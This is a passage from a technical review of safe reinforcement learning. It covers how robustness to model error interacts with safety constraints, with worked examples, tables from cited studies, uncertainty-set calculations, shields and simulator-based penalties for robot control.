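| Cart, 20,000 | Monte Carlo | 4.73 | 5.07 | 5.52 | 6.04 | −0.17 |
| | PPO | 6.97 | 6.16 | 1.25 | 1.50 | −1.06 |
| | MDPO | 12.60 | 9.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −2.75 |
| Cart, 200,000 | Monte Carlo | 8.54 | 6.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −2.46 |
| | PPO | 7.41 | 6.28 | 0.18 | 0.15 | −1.10 |
| | MDPO | 5.84 | 9.77 | 0.13 | 0.04 | +4.02 |
| One product, 16,000 | Monte Carlo | 5.88 | 5.42 | 3.47 | 5.38 | −2.37 |
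| | PPO | 6.56 | 5.55 | 3.32 | 3.45 | −1.14 |
| | MDPO | 6.56 | 6.68 | 2.02 | 2.29 | −0.15 |
| One product, 400,000 | Monte Carlo | 7.09 | 6.03 | 1.81 | 1.81 | −1.06 |
| | PPO | 7.09 | 7.09 | 1.81 | 1.99 | −0.18 |
| | MDPO | 6.56 | 7.09 | 1.81 | 1.99 | +0.35 |
| Three products, 40,000 | PPO | 8.01 | 8.71 | 6.56 | 6.54 | +0.72 |
| | MDPO | 8.47 | 10.38 | 5.53 | 5.39 | +2.04 |
| Three products, 400,000 | PPO | 10.95 | 11.43 | 3.16 | 2.32 | +1.32 |
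| | MDPO | 23.42 | 27.78 | 1.17 | 2.23 | +3.29 |

The interaction is negative in ten of these comparisons and positive in six. One of the positive values, +0.35, is doubtful because it relies on the printed results for ordinary MDPO after 400,000 steps, which are identical to those after 16,000 steps and are probably a copying error. If the real excess was 7.09, as for ordinary PPO, the interaction is −0.18.

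In all six positive cases, robustness made violations worse without a limit. These cases count as amplification under the definition used here, but they resemble the unreliable lift example, in which caution about reward pushed the robot towards danger and the limit held it back. None of the 16 comparisons showed robustness reducing the average excess without a limit and reducing it by more with one.

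The rewards help explain the harm. On the cart task, a learner without a limit earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, however fast the cart moves, so its speed is largely incidental. On the task with three products, earning more goes with breaking the limits. After long training, robustness raised the return of MDPO without a limit from 86.5 to 95.7, and the penalty also rose.

The limit had a much larger effect than robustness. With PPO and MDPO, the limit alone always reduced the excess more than robustness alone. Adding robustness to the limit reduced the excess in six comparisons, increased it in eight and left it about the same in two. But with the augmented variant of MDPO, which Bossens and Nitanda recommend, adding robustness to the limit reduced the excess in five of six comparisons and left it the same in the sixth.

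These figures are averages over test conditions, many of them mild, and the result can differ in the worst condition. After short training on the cart, robustness reduced the average excess of MDPO without a limit from 12.6 to 9.8, but raised its highest excess in any condition from about 38 to about 49. (The highest excesses can be estimated closely from the lowest penalised returns, because the return itself varies by only a few points.) With a limit, neither the robust nor the non-robust version exceeded it by much more than 1. The interaction is therefore about +11 in the worst condition, compared with −2.75 on average. For PPO on the cart, the interaction is negative both on average and in the worst condition.

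It is hard to tell how much of this is chance, because the standard errors measure variation across test conditions rather than across the ten training runs behind each average. One or two unusual runs could have produced the increase from 5.84 to 9.77, which accounts for nearly all of the largest interaction on the cart task.

### How a positive result can mislead

Bossens and Nitanda point out that the return matches the objective of learners without a limit, and the penalised return matches the objective of learners with one. For PPO after long training with three products, robustness adds 1.2 points to the return without a limit and 841 points to the penalised return with one. Most of this 700-fold difference comes from using different measures, since only the penalised return includes the heavily weighted violations. Measured by the penalty in both cases, robustness added 481 points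 of violation without a limit and removed 844 with one.

Using penalised return for all four learners avoids that mistake, but the size of the interaction still depends on the weight $\lambda_{\max}$. Doubling it doubles the contribution of violations, even though the learners' behaviour has not changed.

Bossens and Nitanda also report a signed version of the score, which gives credit for staying below a limit. With three products, a learner can therefore offset a violation of one limit by staying well below another. After long training, the ordinary augmented learner ranks first on the signed score, while its robust counterpart ranks first on the unsigned score.

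Another possible explanation is that constrained tasks leave more room for improvement. On the cart task, the highest possible return is about 63.4. After long training, five of the six learners without a speed limit reached between 62.8 and 63.1, so robustness could hardly raise their return further. A learner with a speed limit earned around 30 to 43 points and had more to gain.

For violations, the limited room for improvement has the opposite effect. After short training, MDPO with a limit had an average excess of only 0.036, so robustness could remove no more than that, and it removed about 78 per cent. Without a limit, it removed 22 per cent of an excess of 12.6. The interaction is therefore negative when measured as a difference and positive when measured as a proportion. The difference is more relevant to deciding how much harm to expect, because 22 per cent of 12.6 is far more than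 78 per cent of 0.036.

The constrained baseline may also be undertrained, which would make robustness look useful merely because it speeds up learning. This happened with the augmented variant on the single-product task. After 16,000 steps, the variant's excess was 1.81 with robustness and 2.89 without it. Robustness slightly raised the excess of unconstrained MDPO, giving an interaction of +1.19. After 400,000 steps, the augmented version without robustness had also reached 1.81, so the early gain came from reaching the same level of violation sooner.

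Of the eight constrained learners on this task, counting the augmented ones, six finished with an excess of 1.81 and almost the same return. They probably found much the same policy, which still broke the limit. Perhaps no policy can meet the limit, in which case the task can only test how closely a learner approaches it. The other two learners, robust PPO and robust MDPO without augmentation, finished with an excess of 1.99. Bossens and Nitanda call robust MDPO the best performer here, which contradicts their table, but they may have meant the augmented version.

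The tuning was uneven as well. Bossens and Nitanda chose batch sizes and multiplier settings for the cart by what they call a limited tuning procedure, and took learning rates for the stock tasks from initial runs with PPO and MDPO. This seems to have hurt the Monte Carlo method's results. With three products, all four versions of it had returns of 46.2 or 46.3 and nearly identical penalties, after both short and long training. Its interaction there is practically zero only because it had learned almost nothing, so the table leaves it out.

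So amplification is still a hypothesis. A better test would train each learner until it stopped improving, try several limits and report the excess for each training run separately. It should also include a learner with a robust reward and a limit checked only on the nominal model. Bossens and Nitanda's robust learners are trained for the worst case of reward alone or of reward and cost together, so we can't tell from their results which part of the robustness interacts with the limit.

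### Partial comparisons

Other experiments each measure one part of the interaction and show what that part can look like. The benefits they report can't be combined to measure the whole interaction, because the studies use different tasks, model errors and measures of harm.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) compares a robust planner with an ordinary one, both without a separate safety constraint. The robust planner, Robust Sparse Sampling, makes a new plan at every step. It simulates several possible next states for each action, does the same from each of those states, and works back from the end to value the actions. The ordinary planner averages the values of the simulated states. The robust one is designed for an adversary that can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to a permanent fail state with value zero, so it replaces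 the highest share $\rho$ of the values with zeros before averaging. For values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and $\rho=0.2$, the ordinary average is 6 and the robust one is 4.

The first test used an 8-by-8 grid representing a slippery frozen lake with holes. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.4, but next to holes the planner's model overestimated this probability by 0.1 to 0.6. The robust planner was given the location and size of these errors, which an operator would rarely know. The table gives the average return over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 0.01. With the correct model, the ordinary planner's average return was 0.249.

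| Error in the model near holes | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 |
| 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.127 |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robustness clearly helped once the error reached 0.2. The gap was largest at 0.2, although Shazman and colleagues describe it as widening with the error. They also write that their method substantially reduces catastrophic failures, but they don't report the number of falls for the lake. The return can't replace that number, because a planner that wandered safely until time ran out would earn almost nothing, as would one that fell into the first hole.

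The second test by Shazman and colleagues does measure failure. A cart must keep a pole upright for 200 steps while random noise disturbs the pole's angle. The noise is much stronger in two narrow strips close to the starting point, but the planner's model assumes weak noise everywhere. Over 500 runs per setting, the ordinary planner succeeded less often as the noise in the strips grew, while the robust planner's success rate stayed roughly constant. The robust planner did worse than the ordinary one when this noise was mildest and better when it was strong. The paper shows these rates only as curves.

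The noise levels may explain this. An episode fails when the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. In a strip, the mildest noise alone would tip an upright pole that far in about 0.4 per cent of steps, and the strongest in about 18 per cent. The total-variation distance between the real and assumed noise is above 0.9 in both cases, so a planner that uses this distance as $\rho$ treats entering a strip as almost certain failure. That is far too cautious for the mildest noise, and it makes the planner insensitive to the noise's actual strength.

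In both tests, an accident ends the run and stops further reward, so optimising reward robustly gives some protection even without a safety constraint. The method also assumes a fail state with no reward. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) lists that assumption as a limitation, along with computation that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. On the lake, four actions with 50 simulated outcomes each give 8 million branches at a depth of three moves and 1.6 billion at four, while the goal is at least 14 moves from the start.

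Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, made the opposite comparison. Both of their learners are robust, and only one has a limit. The learner without a limit, RH-UCRL, is a 2021 algorithm that learns a model from experience, keeps track of how uncertain the model is, and trains against an adversary that disturbs the state at every step. The new algorithm, RHC-UCRL, subtracts a fixed multiple of any violation from the reward:

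$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\bar\pi}\ \Big[J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\max\{0,\ b-J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\}\Big].$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy, $J_r$ is the total reward, and $J_u$ is a total safety score that must reach $b$. The penalty disappears once the policy is safe.

Ganguly and colleagues note that the worst cases for reward and safety can differ, but their formula uses a single adversary for both. This adversary causes a violation only if the penalty outweighs the reward it could remove instead. With $\lambda=30$ and rewards of up to 500, as in their first task, the adversary could in principle ignore violations of up to about 17.

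In that task, a cart balances a pole and its total distance from the centre must stay below 30. RHC-UCRL stayed below this limit, but RH-UCRL was above it from about 1,000 training episodes onward. In the second task, a pendulum incurs a cost whenever it drops below a set height. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit for this task, while RH-UCRL exceeded it throughout the evaluation. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't report the percentage of episodes within the limit. The limit reduced reward on the pendulum but slightly increased it on the cart, perhaps because learning to stay near the centre also makes the pole easier to balance.

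These results show that a robust learner without a limit can be unsafe, and that adding a limit can correct this. But the interaction also depends on how much a limit reduces the harm an ordinary learner does, which Ganguly and colleagues did not measure. An ordinary learner without a limit would have no more incentive than RH-UCRL to stay near the centre, so a limit might well reduce its harm by just as much.

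## Planners that learn their own model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers supplied the nominal model and chose how far reality might depart from it. Many planners instead learn the model from recorded experience, and some also learn the reward and the cost. Such a planner tests hundreds or thousands of action sequences in its learned model and picks the one that looks best. So an error that makes a dangerous sequence look safe is much more likely to affect its behaviour than an error that makes a safe sequence look dangerous.

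### How search finds the errors

Suppose the hospital robot has 100 routes to choose from and a hazard limit of 0.05. Every route has a true hazard of 0.10, and the robot has tried each one 20 times. Its estimates are right on average, but each route has a 12 per cent chance of showing no collisions in 20 trips, so about 12 routes will look perfectly safe. Another 27 or so will show one collision, which puts their estimated hazard exactly at the limit. The planner picks one of these 39 routes and ends up with twice the hazard it is allowed. A single route would appear to meet the limit 39 per cent of the time, but with 100 routes, at least one almost certainly will.

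The same thing happens with neural networks. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, notes that optimisers end up at inputs where a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. The problem is worse for a planner that learns only from recorded data, because it can't try the action and discover the mistake.

This can happen even when a model's predictions are accurate on average. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It describes an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a learned model for balancing a pole on a cart. They found changes that made the controller fail without worsening the model's fit to its validation data. Because they searched for these changes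 deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such errors arise by themselves. It does show that a good validation score is weak evidence that a planner can safely use the model.

### Building an uncertainty set from data

An uncertainty set protects against this kind of selection if it contains the real model. How large the set must be to contain it depends on the data.

Take one state and action with 10 possible next states. After $n$ independent trials, the planner has an observed distribution $\hat p$ and wants to know how far it may be from the real distribution $p$. Their total-variation distance is the largest gap between observed and real probability over all groups $G$ of next states:

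$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p)=\max_G\,\big[\hat p(G)-p(G)\big].$$

For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from its true value) says that the gap reaches $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Ten next states form $2^{10}=1024$ groups. The empty group and the full group can't be wrong, which leaves 1022. Adding up their chances of error gives

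$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p)\ge t\big]\ \le\ 1022\,e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $t$:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1022/0.05)}{2n}}\approx\frac{2.23}{\sqrt n}.$$

The radius is about 0.22 after 100 trials and 0.022 after 10,000. (In $L_1$ distance, both figures double.) Even the smaller radius matters over a long task. By the earlier bound on accumulated error, the estimate of discounted harm could be off by as much as 2 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound exceeds the largest possible total.

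This calculation covers one state and action, but the real model has to lie in the set for every state-action pair simultaneously. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent chance of error among all the pairs. With 10,000 pairs, each gets $0.05/10{,}000$, and the radius grows by only 39 per cent because it depends on the number of pairs only through a logarithm. Collecting the data is the greater burden, since 10,000 trials of each pair come to 100 million transitions.

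*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker) describes the common alternative of giving each transition probability its own confidence interval. One such interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. If an outcome never occurred in $n$ trials, the interval's upper end is $1-(\tau/2)^{1/n}$, where $\tau$ is the chance of error allowed for that one probability. The table's last column uses this formula, with the 5 per cent chance of error divided among 100,000 transitions (10,000 pairs with 10 next states each).

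| Trials per pair | Radius, one pair | Radius, 10,000 pairs | Interval's upper end for an unseen outcome, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.0015 |

After 10,000 trials without an accident, the $L_1$ set still lets the adversary give the accident a probability as high as 0.031, about twenty times what the interval allows. Intervals are therefore the better choice for rare accidents.

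They would also stop the robot from being misled by having 100 routes to choose from. With the correction for 100 routes, 20 trips without a collision only show that a route's hazard is below 0.34, so the planner would reject every route. To accept a route under the limit of 0.05, it would need 162 trips without a collision. A route with a real hazard of 0.10 has about 4 chances in 100 million of passing that test.

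Both constructions give rectangular sets, which ignore any connection between the unknown probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues use such connections where their form is known. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels, and its chance of success at each position is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, with known weights $v$ and unknown reliabilities $\theta$. Suppose the data give a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the chance of success where each channel has weight 0.5, and 0.7 to 0.9 where the first channel has all the weight. The second channel's reliability must then be between 0.3 and 0.9, even if the rover has never relied on that channel alone.

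In benchmark tests, Schnitzer and colleagues obtained much tighter estimates this way than with separate intervals. The resulting set is not rectangular, so they enlarge it to one that standard algorithms can handle. The guarantee also depends on the formula. If the formula leaves out a third channel that matters, the set may not contain the real model.

### Disagreement among neural networks

Counting transitions doesn't work when the state is a camera image or a list of joint angles, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Planners with neural networks therefore often train an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. A robust planner can treat the networks as a small uncertainty set and plan for the one that predicts the worst outcome.

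No theorem guarantees that reality lies within this set. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained four or five networks, each on 80 per cent of the data, so any two shared at least three quarters of their training data. If the data include no glass doors, all of the networks may predict that the robot can drive through one, and their disagreement will then be close to zero. A confidence interval for a probability, by contrast, runs from 0 to 1 when there are no data.

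Researchers can check an ensemble by comparing its predicted uncertainty with its actual errors. But Wang and colleagues point out in their review that an ensemble can be well calibrated on average and still be poorly calibrated on rare hazards or on the plans that a planner selects. For example, the estimates for the robot's 100 routes were right on average but wrong for every route that passed the test.

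### Planning with learned dynamics and costs

The robust cross-entropy method was an early planner that learned both its dynamics and its safety cost. It uses an ensemble for the dynamics and a classifier that labels states as safe or unsafe. At every step, it does the following:

1. It draws 500 sequences of eight actions from a normal distribution.
2. Each network predicts the path that every sequence would lead to, and the classifier labels the states along it.
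3. The reward of a sequence is its average over the networks. A step counts as unsafe if any network's path is unsafe at that step.
4. The planner discards the unsafe sequences, keeps up to 12 of the rest with the highest rewards, and fits the next normal distribution to them. If every sequence is unsafe, it keeps the 12 with the lowest cost.
5. After at most eight rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

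Liu and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. They compared it with two planners that had the same networks and classifier but subtracted a penalty for unsafe states from the reward instead of discarding sequences. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

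| Task | Unsafe sequences discarded | Penalty, cross-entropy search | Penalty, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Discarding unsafe sequences reduced violations by 62 to 95 per cent, with slightly lower reward. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalised cross-entropy search does worse because unsafe sequences pull it towards the hazard. Near a hazard, most sampled sequences may be unsafe, but the search still fits its next distribution to 12 sequences, including unsafe ones.

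Despite the method's name, this is evidence for the constraint rather than for robustness, because all three planners used the same ensemble. Liu and colleagues report no ablation that replaces the worst network in step 3 with the average one, so the robust part may have contributed a lot or nothing.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, combine a planner with a cautious learned policy in a system called SPOWL. It has one dynamics network and an ensemble of cost predictors. The planner looks only three steps ahead. It uses the highest cost that any predictor gives for those steps, then adds learned estimates of the reward and cost after them.

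SPOWL keeps only plans whose predicted reward and cost are both at least as good as the average for sequences drawn from the cautious policy, instead of using a fixed limit. Before acting, it compares the plan's first action with the policy's own, and carries out the planned action only if, according to the learned values, its reward is at least as high and its cost is no higher. In the tests, more than 60 per cent of actions came from plans.

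Latyshev and colleagues avoided fixed limits because they found them hard to set. Even a limit of 1 on the cost of a three-step plan permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. With a limit on the estimated long-run cost, the planner rejects nearly every plan early in training, when the policy is unsafe and the estimates are high, so it explores very little.

The relative threshold only requires a plan to be as safe as the policy, so if the policy is dangerous, the plan can be too. The final comparison may not catch this, because it relies on the same learned cost values. Wang and colleagues recommend that safeguards use partly independent evidence, so that one faulty component can't cause them all to fail.

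On seven simulated tasks, SPOWL's cost per episode was between 0.3 and 5.4, compared with between 34 and 179 for the unconstrained planner it builds on. Its reward was 2 to 70 per cent lower. SafeDreamer, an earlier world-model method, had no violations on four of the tasks but earned little reward there. On the task with a four-legged "ant", its zero cost is not evidence of skill, because it could not start collecting data. It needs episodes of more than 16 steps, and episodes on that task can end sooner.

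Most of the protection again seems to come from the constraint, though the main comparison adds the cautious policy, the thresholds and the switching all at once. Latyshev and colleagues also tested different levels of pessimism about cost. Training the long-run cost estimates on the lowest value in the ensemble led to dangerous violations, while training them on the highest led to overestimated costs and worse solutions, so they chose the average. For training the policy, the highest value was generally safer than the average, but on two tasks it reduced reward without improving safety. These results concern errors in the cost, but SPOWL has only one dynamics network, so its planner has no protection against a wrong prediction of where the robot will go.

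### Convex planning with a learned barrier

Sampling can miss a safe plan because none of the sampled sequences is safe. Younger's planner instead builds the safety condition into an optimisation problem. It learns from recorded runs of a simulated robot, with about 0.88 million transitions for one task and 1.15 million for a harder one with more obstacles.

One of its networks, the barrier, predicts the distance to the nearest hazard. Let $h$ be this distance minus a margin $\epsilon$. The planner requires

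$$h(z_{k+1})\ \ge\ 0.95\,h(z_k)$$

at every step $k$ of the plan, where $z_k$ is the model's internal description of the state. The robot may therefore use up at most 5 per cent of its remaining distance per step. If it starts 1 metre outside the margin, it must still be at least 0.95 metres outside after one step and 0.60 metres after ten.

The networks are nonlinear, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The planner starts from a sampled plan, replaces each network with a linear approximation around that plan, and solves the resulting convex problem. It then checks the new plan in the full model and accepts it only if the improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted. It repeats this up to 40 times.

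Younger keeps the linear approximations accurate by limiting how fast the networks' slopes can change. If $\beta$ bounds that rate for a network, the error of its linear approximation is at most $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ for a change $\Delta$ in the input. This error is measured against the learned model, so the bound doesn't limit how far the learned model is from reality.

The design has no uncertainty set, so only the margin can protect against model error. On the easier task, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 57 per cent without a margin to 7 per cent with a margin of 0.5 metres. On the harder task, it fell from 37 per cent to 13 per cent at margins of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, but rose to 43 per cent at 0.5 metres. The harder task has so many obstacles that a wide margin often leaves no permitted plan. At 0.5 metres, the planner failed on 26 per cent of steps to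 find a nearby plan that met the barrier condition.

Younger's tests don't include a planner without the barrier, so they can't show how much the constraint contributes. They mainly compare search methods. Over 240 pairs of episodes, the convex planner had violations in 21 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for each of two sampling planners that used the same barrier and the same computing time. The difference could easily be chance, and it disappeared over all six trained models. Adding a robust planner would be useful, because the results for different margins already provide the kind of baseline the earlier simulation studies lacked.

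With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations followed a plan that had already failed the barrier condition in the learned model. The main problem in these tests was therefore that the planner had no fallback when the model predicted danger, rather than the model wrongly predicting that dangerous plans were safe. An uncertainty set would not have provided a fallback. Younger suggests using the failed condition to trigger a separate fallback controller.

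### Shields built from a set of models

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. It needs a model to decide which actions are unsafe, and if that model is wrong, the shield may let unsafe actions through. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building the shield from an uncertainty set.

The method first samples every state-action pair in a simulator and computes Clopper–Pearson intervals with a joint confidence of 95 per cent. Robust value iteration then finds, for each state, the lowest risk of breaking the safety rule that any policy can guarantee under the worst model these intervals allow. Finally, PPO, an ordinary learning algorithm, maximises reward using only the choices that the shield permits.

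The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the remaining probability with which the agent may break the rule. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst model in the set, is no higher than the current one. Each state's budget must be at least its lowest guaranteed risk, and a state where the agent has broken the rule counts as 1.

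Suppose the rule forbids skids and the hospital robot reaches the corner with a budget of 0.10. Taking the corner slowly has a worst-case skid probability of 0.035, so the shield permits it. This leaves a budget of about 0.067 for the rest of the trip, because $0.035\times1+0.965\times0.067\approx0.10$. Taking the corner fast has a worst-case skid probability of 0.15, which exceeds the budget. If the robot chooses its speed at random and no risk remains after the corner, the shield lets it go fast up to 57 per cent of the time, as the robust constraint did. A shield built from the point estimate of 0.05 would let it go fast every time.

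Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits keeps the risk within the limit for every model in the set. If the set contains the real model, the limit also holds in reality, even while the agent is learning. They also prove that, under some conditions, the shield permits a policy that earns almost as much as any safe policy. The budget gives the agent the memory that robust constrained problems require, and lets it assign more risk to states where risk is unavoidable instead of enforcing the same requirement everywhere.

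The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever the researchers could construct them. A shield built from point estimates often failed to meet it at small and moderate sample sizes, although it often earned a high reward. Both kinds of shield impose the same limit, so the comparison is close to an ablation of robustness, and the result favours robustness. The experiments don't measure what the constraint contributes, because every learner had a shield.

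The measured safety figures are less convincing than the theorem. Each comes from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a real violation rate of up to about 6 per cent. Robustness also has a drawback when data are scarce. In one version of Pacman, the sets were so wide at small sample sizes that no shield could guarantee the required probability. With more data, the sets shrank and the reward approached that of a shield built from the exact model, so robustness should matter less as data accumulate.

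Handling an event that never occurs in the samples requires an extra assumption. Either the designer knows which transitions are possible, or every possible transition has a known minimum probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both assumptions. If the assumed minimum is 0.01 but an accident has a probability of 0.001, the shield may rule the accident out, and the guarantee no longer applies.

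Shields that replace an action with a safer one can also corrupt the data used to train the next model. Suppose the robot proposes to take the corner fast, but the shield slows it down and it gets round safely. If the log pairs the proposed action with the outcome, the next model will learn that going fast is safe, and more such data will narrow its intervals around the wrong value. Wang and colleagues stress in their review that a model of the physical world needs the action the robot carried out.

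### What each kind of limit assumes

These planners also differ in what they limit. The robust cross-entropy method tries to avoid every predicted violation, SPOWL trains its policy to keep an expected cost low, and the robust shield limits the probability of breaking a rule. Another option is to limit tail risk, usually measured as the average harm in the worst few per cent of runs.

Suppose policy A causes 1 unit of harm in 10 per cent of runs, and policy B causes 10 units in 1 per cent. Both cause 0.10 units per run on average, so only a limit on something other than average harm can distinguish them.

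| Limit | Policy A | Policy B | What the planner has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of at most 0.10 | Meets it | Meets it | Average harm |
| Harm in at most 5% of runs | Exceeds it (10%) | Meets it (1%) | Probability of harm |
| Average harm of at most 1.5 in the worst 5% of runs | Meets it (1) | Exceeds it (2) | Size and probability of rare harms |

According to Wang and colleagues, an expected-cost limit needs an accurate cost, and a chance limit needs credible probabilities. A tail-risk limit needs a good estimate of the worst cases, for which data are scarcest, and a robust limit needs a justifiable uncertainty set.

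A learned model can make all of the first three limits fail at once. A sample of 100 runs of policy B has a 37 per cent chance of containing no accident. If it contains none, the estimated average harm, probability of harm and tail risk are all zero, so B passes all three limits. A robust version of any of these limits could reject B, but only if its uncertainty set allows for accidents that the data don't contain. An ensemble trained on those 100 runs may well not allow for them.

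### Errors in the learned cost

Planning for the worst dynamics doesn't correct errors in a learned cost, just as it doesn't correct them in a hand-written one. In the robust cross-entropy method, each network predicts a different path, but the same classifier evaluates all of them. If it wrongly labels a vase as safe to touch, a path into the vase counts as safe whichever network predicts it.

Classifiers are prone to this because violations are rare in the data. If 1 per cent of recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is 99 per cent accurate but useless for planning. Liu and colleagues responded by storing safe and unsafe examples separately and capping the ratio of safe to unsafe ones in training. Younger's barrier learns a distance instead of a yes-or-no label, so every state near a hazard provides information, but the robot's sensors have to measure that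 distance. The robust shield does not learn the cost, but its designer has to label the states correctly.

A planner could also put an interval around the cost and use its upper end. If the learned cost is too low by at most $u$ at every step, the discounted total is too low by at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. With $u=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this error is at most 1 out of a possible 100, while an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities could change the total by up to 99. But a classifier that misses a hazard is wrong by the full cost of 1 in that state, and a planner seeking reward may go there repeatedly. So a small average error in the cost is no more reassuring than a small average error in the dynamics.

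Wang and colleagues distinguish costs that a model underestimates from costs that the designer left out. More data can correct an underestimate but not an omission, because no label in the data marks the omitted harm. For example, if the designer left out the harm of a robot forcing patients to jump aside, every cost predictor in an ensemble trained on those labels would predict zero cost for frightening them.

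Even a correct cost is of little use if the model's compressed description of the world omits the information needed to predict it. A model trained mainly to predict reward may discard information about a wet patch on the floor if the patch rarely affects delivery times. SPOWL trains its description to predict costs as well as rewards, which should preserve the information that the cost labels depend on. Latyshev and colleagues also tried training the model to reconstruct its full observations, but this did not improve safety and considerably reduced reward.

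## Evidence from physical systems

Tests on physical robots give the most direct evidence on whether robustness protects against errors that nobody prepared for. In a simulated test, researchers choose how the world will differ from the model, whereas a physical robot may differ from it in ways the simulator leaves out, such as slipping tyres or a slow motor. Hardware tests are slow and can damage the robot, so many consist of only five or ten runs.

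In one of the most useful of these tests, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared learners that had the same cost limit, with and without a penalty that protects the limit against model error, on two robots.

### A penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR builds on domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators with different physical parameters. Plain domain randomisation applies the cost limit to the average over the simulators, which is weaker than a robust constraint. Suppose the delivery robot trains in two equally likely simulators, with skid probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 at the fast corner. The average of 0.10 just meets the robot's limit, but if the real probability is 0.15, the robot exceeds the limit by 50%, even though it trained in a simulator with that probability.

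More simulators don't help if they are all wrong in the same direction. In one version of an example by As and colleagues, every simulator gives a rewarding action a 55 per cent chance of leading to a harmful state, while the real chance is 60 per cent. The policy goes right up to the safety limit in simulation, so it exceeds that limit in reality.

SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. To see how large it must be, let $P$ be one simulator and $V^\star(s)$ the real expected future cost from state $s$ under the policy. The earlier formula for the error in total cost also holds with the two models exchanged:

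$$C(\pi,P^\star)-C(\pi,P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\sum_{s'}\big(P^\star(s_t,a_t,s')-P(s_t,a_t,s')\big)V^\star(s')\Big].$$

The expectation now covers the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so the learner can take these errors into account during training. Suppose $V^\star$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. Let $W(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next-state distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Each inner sum is then at most $L\,W(s_t,a_t)$. If a simulator misplaces a car by 2 centimetres and each centimetre changes the future cost by at most 0.1, for example, the error is at most 0.2. Adding up the steps gives

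$$C(\pi,P^\star)\ \le\ \mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma L\,W(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's total cost in the simulator with a penalty of $\gamma L W$ at each step. If this penalised total is at most $d$, the real cost is at most $d$ too. The same holds for the average over many simulators, because the inequality is true for each of them. (The formula in the paper makes the penalty larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the argument needs.)

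The argument assumes that the simulators have the correct cost function and starting conditions, and that some policy meets the penalised limit. It also assumes that $L$ is finite, which is demanding near obstacles, where a centimetre can separate a near miss from a crash.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows $L$ or $W$ in advance, because both depend on the real robot. SPiDR replaces the penalty with $\lambda\,v(s,a)$, where $v$ is the variance of the next states predicted by a group of simulators and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. As and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, this penalty is large enough with high probability, provided that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators, the state space is bounded and the predicted next states always have some spread. But the suitable $\lambda$ depends on $L$ and on how close the simulators are to reality. If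 the simulators all leave out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, as can those of an ensemble of neural networks. The theorem therefore supports the form of the penalty, but an engineer can't use it to work out how large the penalty should be.

### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

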